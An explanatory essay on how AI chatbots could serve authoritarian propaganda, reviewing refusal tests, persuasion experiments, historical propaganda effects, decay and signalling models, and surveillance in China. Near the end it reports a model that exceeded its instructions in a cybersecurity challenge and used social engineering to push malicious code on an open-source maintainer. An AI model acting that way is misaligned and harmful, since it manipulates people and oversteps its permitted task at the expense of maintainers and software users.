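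The board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, ran these tests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five flyers criticising Xi but wrote all five criticising Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid these refusals.

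Most authoritarian governments have no leading AI company to regulate. In Turkmenistan or Belarus, people who want a good chatbot probably have to use a foreign one. Their governments then influence its answers mainly through the text they publish, and both countries' languages are among those in which state media make up the largest share of the web.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

None of these studies measured whether chatbots' answers change what citizens believe. Waight and colleagues worry that people will trust propaganda more when they can't see where it came from. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". This concern has some support, because popular commentators in Beijing lost their influence over internet users who thought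 the commentators were part of a propaganda campaign.

But slanted answers can matter only if people ask about politics. Such conversations are rare, which may explain much of why a covertly persuasive chatbot had almost no effect over eight weeks. People who do ask about politics may not want information. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, Waight and colleagues found that half were for help writing school essays or work documents. A student who needs an essay on Party policy may want the official line and learn nothing new from it. About 30 percent of the requests were for information or opinions, and those users are more likely to learn from the answer.

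Refusals could have a different effect, which is to keep people from learning about a subject at all. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a banned subject may ask a chatbot about it only to test the censorship, so they lose little when it refuses. But someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo loses the chance to find out who he was. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign people a censored or an uncensored chatbot for several months, let them ask whatever they liked, and then test both their knowledge and their opinions. A survey of opinions alone could miss the effect, because people can't form an opinion of a protest they have never heard of.

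## Why the effects range from zero to large, and what AI changes

A state chatbot would mostly reach people whom television, schoolbooks and censors already influence. We can better judge how much it could add if we know why some of the older methods changed national election results and others changed almost nothing. The table compares the main cases, with effects in percentage points (pp) unless otherwise noted.

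| Case | Rival messages | Exposure chosen? | Prior attitudes | Duration | Force behind it | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late campaign contact, US | Free | No, but easy to ignore | Well-known parties | One contact | None | Vote choice | 0.13 |
| Fox News, US, 1996–2000 | Free | Yes | Mixed | Up to 4 years | None | Votes | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Anti-Nazi radio, Germany, 1930 | Off the air, free in print | Yes | Nazis a small but growing party | About a year | Little | Votes | Nazis lost 4.1 |
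| Nazi radio, Germany, 1933 | Off the air, under attack elsewhere | Yes | Well-known parties | 5 weeks | Terror | Votes | Nazis gained 2.9 |
| RTLM, Rwanda | Newspapers few could read | Yes | Hostility in wartime | About a year | Militias and army | Prosecutions | 10% of participants |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Dominated other channels | Yes | Ruling party new | One campaign | None | Votes | Ruling party lost 8.9 |
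| Russian television in Ukraine, 2014 | Free | Yes | Deeply divided | Years | None over voters | Votes | Large gain among the pro-Russian, none or a loss among others |
| New politics textbooks, China | Censored | No | Still forming | 3 years | Schools and exams | Later survey answers | 0.1 to 0.2 SD |
| Hard propaganda, China, 2016 | Censored | No | Mixed | One message | State power | Stated willingness to protest | Fell 7 points |
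| Russian agency's posts, US, 2016 | Free | Partly | Mostly strong Republicans | 8 months | None | Vote choice | None detected |
| Chatbots in British experiments | Absent during the conversation | No | Mixed | 9 minutes | None | Immediate survey answers | 9.4 points |
| Covert chatbot, US | Free | The tool, not the topic | Opposed to the message | 8 weeks | None | Survey answers | 1 |

The last column mixes votes, survey answers and prosecutions, so the effects can't be ranked by size. A point on a survey scale is much easier to gain than a point of the vote. The cases also differ in many ways, and twelve are too few to separate the causes statistically, but they do show where each explanation fails.

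### Testing the explanations

The usual explanation, that propaganda works when nobody can answer it, fits only some of the results. It fits the near-zero effects of campaign contact, the Russian agency's posts and the covert chatbot, all in a country full of rival messages. But NTV had the largest effect on votes in the table, even though the government dominated the rest of Russian television. NTV told viewers things they could not hear on any other national channel. Reading the Chinese state's familiar arguments for foreign aid did not change people's minds on average, although the state censors its critics.

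One more message has little effect on people who have already heard many, whichever side those came from. Suppose a person's opinion depends on the last 100 political messages they noticed, 50 for the government and 50 against. If a favourable message replaces an unfavourable one, the favourable share rises from 50 to 51 percent. If censors remove all the unfavourable messages, it rises to 100 percent. People don't form opinions this mechanically, but the example shows why testing one leaflet reveals little about the effect of a media monopoly. Several of the smallest effects in the table come from adding messages where people already receive many, whereas the studies of German radio, NTV and Fox compare places with and without a whole channel.

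Audience size explains more of the difference. Nazi radio moved the vote several times as much as Fox did, but it persuaded about 10 percent of the listeners it could have won over, which is within Fox's range of 3 to 28 percent. The median rate for the Chinese textbooks was 8 percent. These rates depend on rough guesses about who was listening, but they give no sign that dictators' messages are unusually convincing. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because canvassers who spoke to American voters face to face won almost no votes.

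Prior knowledge helps explain that failure. Those voters already knew the parties well, while Russians knew little about a ruling party that was only a few months old. The role of prior sympathies is harder to interpret, because broadcasts in Germany and Ukraine worked best on people who already leaned towards the message, but chatbots arguing for American candidates had the most effect on opponents. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues may explain part of this difference. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while signing increased mostly among people who had agreed. Denouncing a neighbour or writing to a newspaper is an act, like signing a petition, so we would expect propaganda to increase it more among sympathisers. This does not fully explain the results in Ukraine, where the broadcasts also changed attitudes.

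Large effects do not require coercion, since NTV and the anti-Nazi broadcasts of 1930 had the two largest effects on votes and neither was backed by terror. Coercion probably affects what people do more than what they think. In the Chinese experiment, hard propaganda made people less willing to protest but also worsened their view of the country, and persuasion alone would not do both.

Finally, researchers may have chosen unusually striking cases. Kalla and Broockman searched for unpublished campaign experiments, but there is no similar archive to search for natural experiments on dictators' broadcasts. A historian who finds that a station had no effect may never write it up. This could greatly inflate the published effects. Suppose broadcasts everywhere moved votes by 1 point, each study had a standard error of 1 point, and journals published only statistically significant results. About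 one study in six would appear, and the published effects would average 2.5 points.

Selective publication probably makes the published effects too large, but it can't easily explain why German radio hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933. The same studies also report failures, such as no clear effect on synagogue attacks in 1938. The differences between cases are therefore mostly real. They seem to depend mainly on how much of a message is new to its audience, how many people receive it and for how long. Competing messages matter largely because people who have heard both sides have less left to learn.

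### What AI does to each condition

Producing content more cheaply does little for a regime by itself. If people notice only 100 messages, a government that writes ten times as many as before gains nothing unless its messages displace its critics'. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, divides methods of control into suppressing information and producing it, and notes that abundant content and fragmented audiences limit anyone's ability to make the whole public see the same thing. AI adds to that abundance. Networks of AI-run accounts posing as citizens might reach people through communities they already follow, but there is little evidence of such networks operating yet.

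Making conversations more persuasive increases their effect on each person but doesn't increase the number of people reached. This should matter most on subjects people know little about, such as a new law or a distant conflict, where a chatbot may be the first source they consult.

AI does not silence a government's rivals, but a state that controls the main assistant can have it make the government's case and leave out the critics'. The state can also hide the instructions it gave, and it has no reason to disclose them or its intent to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing them its exact instructions weakened its estimated effect on all 60 British policy issues tested.

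A state can also make people use its chatbot, and Kalla's reassuring conclusion about democracies does not cover that case. Pupils might have to defend government policy to a chatbot that detects empty answers. This would be harder to fake than scrolling through a study app, though some pupils would presumably use another chatbot to write their answers.

### From eight weeks to many years

In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot moved opinion on one economic policy by 1 point. If a regime built the same bias into an assistant that half of all adults use, the average shift on that policy across all adults would be half a point after eight weeks (0.5 × 1).

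The longer-term effect depends on how much of each gain survives while new conversations add more. If each eight-week period adds e points, and a share r of the previous total survives, the shift among users after n periods is

shift = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

A year has 6.5 such periods. With e equal to 1, the results in percentage points are:

| Share surviving each eight weeks | Users after 1 year | Users after 5 years | All adults after 5 years |
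|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues points to the first row. If about 40 percent of an effect survives one month and the rest keeps fading at that rate, slightly less than 20 percent survives eight weeks. But the fading seems to slow. When Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert humans, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If 15 percent of each period's gain never faded, the shift among users would reach nearly 6 points in five years, but no one has followed people long enough to know whether this happens.

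The starting figure is just as uncertain. The true covert effect may be zero, in which case five years of it would also have no effect, or it may be two or three times as large as the estimate. The formula also doesn't account for people probably becoming harder to persuade once they have heard the arguments.

A state assistant could slant its answers on hundreds of subjects, but the effects would not simply add up. If it moved opinion by 1 point on each of ten policies, average agreement with the government would rise by 1 point, not 10. Agreeing with the government's views also doesn't always lead people to support it more. Chinese nationalist videos, for example, made viewers more hostile to foreigners without improving their opinion of the government's performance. But someone who never asks about a particular economic policy may still ask about some political subject every week, and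 a consistent slant across those answers could create a general impression that an experiment on one policy would not detect.

Unlike Kalla's chatbot, a regime's assistant would often reassure people who already agreed, and censors would hide many of the objections, so its influence could last longer. But if these people already get the same messages from state television, much of the resulting support would exist without AI.

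### Whether cheap words still signal strength

According to the signalling account, propaganda can deter opponents who don't believe it, because only a strong state could impose it on everyone. AI might weaken this effect by letting weak governments mass-produce praise of themselves too.

Let B be what a regime gains if people think it is strong, m the cost of making the propaganda, and k the cost of making people sit through it, which is lower for a strong regime. People can tell the two kinds of regime apart only if

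m + k(strong) < B < m + k(weak)

Suppose B is 12, m is 6, and k is 2 for a strong regime and 10 for a weak one. The strong regime spends 8 to gain 12. The weak regime would have to spend 16 for the same gain, so it doesn't try. If AI cuts m to zero, the weak regime spends only 10 and can profitably copy the display, so people can no longer use it to judge a regime's strength. The strong regime can set itself apart again by demanding something harder to enforce, such as a weekly test instead of a nightly broadcast.

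How much this matters depends on how large m was to begin with. A single editor wrote the gushing poem about Xi Jinping. It is harder to get millions of employees and students to study such material and to discourage them from mocking it in public. Huang first found evidence of signalling in compulsory university courses, which AI does not make much easier to impose. The signal therefore probably lies mainly in the compulsion, and making content easier to produce should not destroy it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same poem, telling some readers that AI wrote it and others that civil servants have to study it.

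Pro-government online comments are meant to show that the government is popular rather than powerful. Once people know AI can write such comments, they may discount real support as well as fake. They may also discount signs of opposition online, which would help a ruler whose unhappy citizens each think they are alone. A large crowd in a public square would then become more informative for both sides.

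### What rulers would do with cheaper persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models what distribution of public opinion a ruling elite would choose if AI made persuasion cheap. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change at random. It can enact the policy it prefers only if at least half the public supports that policy, and enacting it is worth H to the elite. The cost of shifting public opinion rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving it 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10.

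For example, let the cost be k times the square of the number of points moved, and let H be 100. If k is 1, the elite will pay to move opinion by up to 10 points to enact a policy today, because moving it 10 points costs 100. If AI cuts k to a quarter, the limit doubles to 20 points.

In this model, a single elite may move opinion towards an even split but never away from it. Suppose 60 percent of people support the policy the elite wants today, but there is an even chance that it will want the other one tomorrow. With k at a quarter, winning over the 10 points it would then need would cost 25, so the expected cost of doing nothing today is 12.5. If the elite instead spends 2.8 today to lower support to about 57 percent, the expected cost tomorrow falls to 5.6, for a total of 8.4. The elite therefore saves by shrinking its own majority, because a more evenly divided public makes it less expensive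 to change policy later. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite does this in more situations and reaches an even split sooner.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, a divided public is also easy for the rival to win back. Each elite may therefore want to push opinion just far enough that the other would not pay to reverse it. That threshold is 10 points past an even split when k is 1 and 20 points when k is a quarter. In Kunievsky's simulations, once persuasion becomes cheap enough, neither elite can protect a majority in this way, and opinion moves back towards an even split. With two elites, cheaper persuasion can therefore either increase or reduce polarisation.

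The model helps explain why a fully convinced public can be a burden. China's state media spent almost three years defending lockdowns and then had to argue for reopening. But the model fits a dictator's main problem, staying in power, less well because its elite cares only about policies. A ruler who always wants to stay in power has little need to insure against changing his mind. He may also want far more than half the public behind him to discourage plotters and protesters, whom the model leaves out. Kunievsky also assumes that AI sharply lowers the cost of changing mass opinion. AI has clearly lowered the cost of writing messages, but getting people's attention is still expensive.

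### Fewer protests without persuasion

A regime can also get people to acquiesce without changing their minds. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial-recognition software helped Chinese authorities prevent unrest. It combined data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020 with data on about 28,000 contracts that police and other public security bodies awarded to facial-recognition companies.

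Public security agencies bought more of this software in the quarter after local unrest, so the places with the most software may also have had the most unrest, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether it also breaks out locally. The researchers used an algorithm to select the conditions that best predicted unrest, then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more software.

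A one-standard-deviation increase in facial-recognition software reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Software combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, but cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. Facial-recognition software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the cause was simply a capable local government that liked new technology.

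However, the police did not buy the software at random, and the result for software without cameras is only borderline significant in the simplest analysis. Censorship may also have kept some unrest out of the news reports the researchers counted, although they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

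The software may have helped police find protesters, or people may have stayed at home because they expected cameras to recognise them. In either case, fewer protests are not evidence that propaganda persuaded anyone. Language models could extend this surveillance to conversations, since a state-run assistant could record everything people ask it. Talgatova describes monitoring as a foundation for both censorship and propaganda, because it helps a regime decide whom to target and which stories to promote. But if users suspect that the police read their questions, they may stop asking about politics. The assistant would then help keep them quiet, but it could no longer be used to persuade them.

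### The dispute over what comes next

Sam Altman predicted in October 2023, in a post that Tadepalli reproduces, that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it did so in general intelligence. AI has since beaten elite debaters in text conversations, but its lead disappeared when it had to match the length and speed of their messages. Its advantage may therefore come from writing quickly rather than from exceptional rhetoric.

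That reply is not conclusive. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well as the standard version. Speed also helps a government that wants to hold a million conversations at once.

Low reply rates to campaign chatbots in free countries fit Simon's September 2026 forecast that the difficulty of getting attention will keep limiting AI persuasion. But a government can get attention much more easily if it controls the main assistant or makes people use it for schoolwork. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which he defines as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, from deception, and such a government would have no reason to limit itself to persuasion.

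In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that success in experiments does not carry over to real politics. He points out that participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default. He also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts opposing American limits on chip exports changed anyone's mind. He is right that nobody has found a large effect outside experiments, but small effects would be very hard to detect in election results. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could control what a platform recommends. That control is closer to the power a government has over a national assistant.

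The technology is improving too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a human message. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about one and a half times as effective as an advertisement. The two studies used different human messages, so comparing them can't show exactly how much of the difference came from better models.

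Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects more serious harm. He thinks AI is reasonably likely to become significantly more persuasive than the best humans in the near future. He means something like being substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, not hypnosis. He also counts the power to change what people think others will do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup, which would not require changing public opinion.

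There are already signs of AI targeting individuals in this way. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of research by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident shows that a model may try to manipulate someone in an important position, but it doesn't show that a model would succeed with a general.

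Linch's earlier analysis also gives a reason to doubt that experiments always exaggerate persuasive effects. Linch reports that GPT-4o scored around the 78th percentile of human writers when OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments, but around the 98th when researchers secretly used it on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. There, it posed as people such as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, but a propagandist could also use such lies, which most research ethics boards would forbid.

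The main weakness in Linch's forecast is the step from winning arguments to leading people. Successful politicians also depend on organisations, reputations and years of personal trust, and experiments with short conversations do not test whether AI can acquire these. Linch accepts that the real world has been mostly unaffected so far, and that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other office workers do. He takes this as a sign that AI cannot yet persuade at a professional level. It could also mean that few organisations have seriously tried using AI to persuade, which would weaken Tadepalli's argument. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated, which casts some doubt on the order Altman predicted.

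In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that AI could become a superhuman persuader without manipulating anyone, by finding actions that benefit both the persuader and the other person and presenting true evidence that they do. This is plausible, but a government that wins support by offering people something they want is not manufacturing consent. Where the government's interests conflict with the public's, it has fewer honest arguments. It might still use the method on the few thousand officers and officials it most needs, by working out what each of them would accept.
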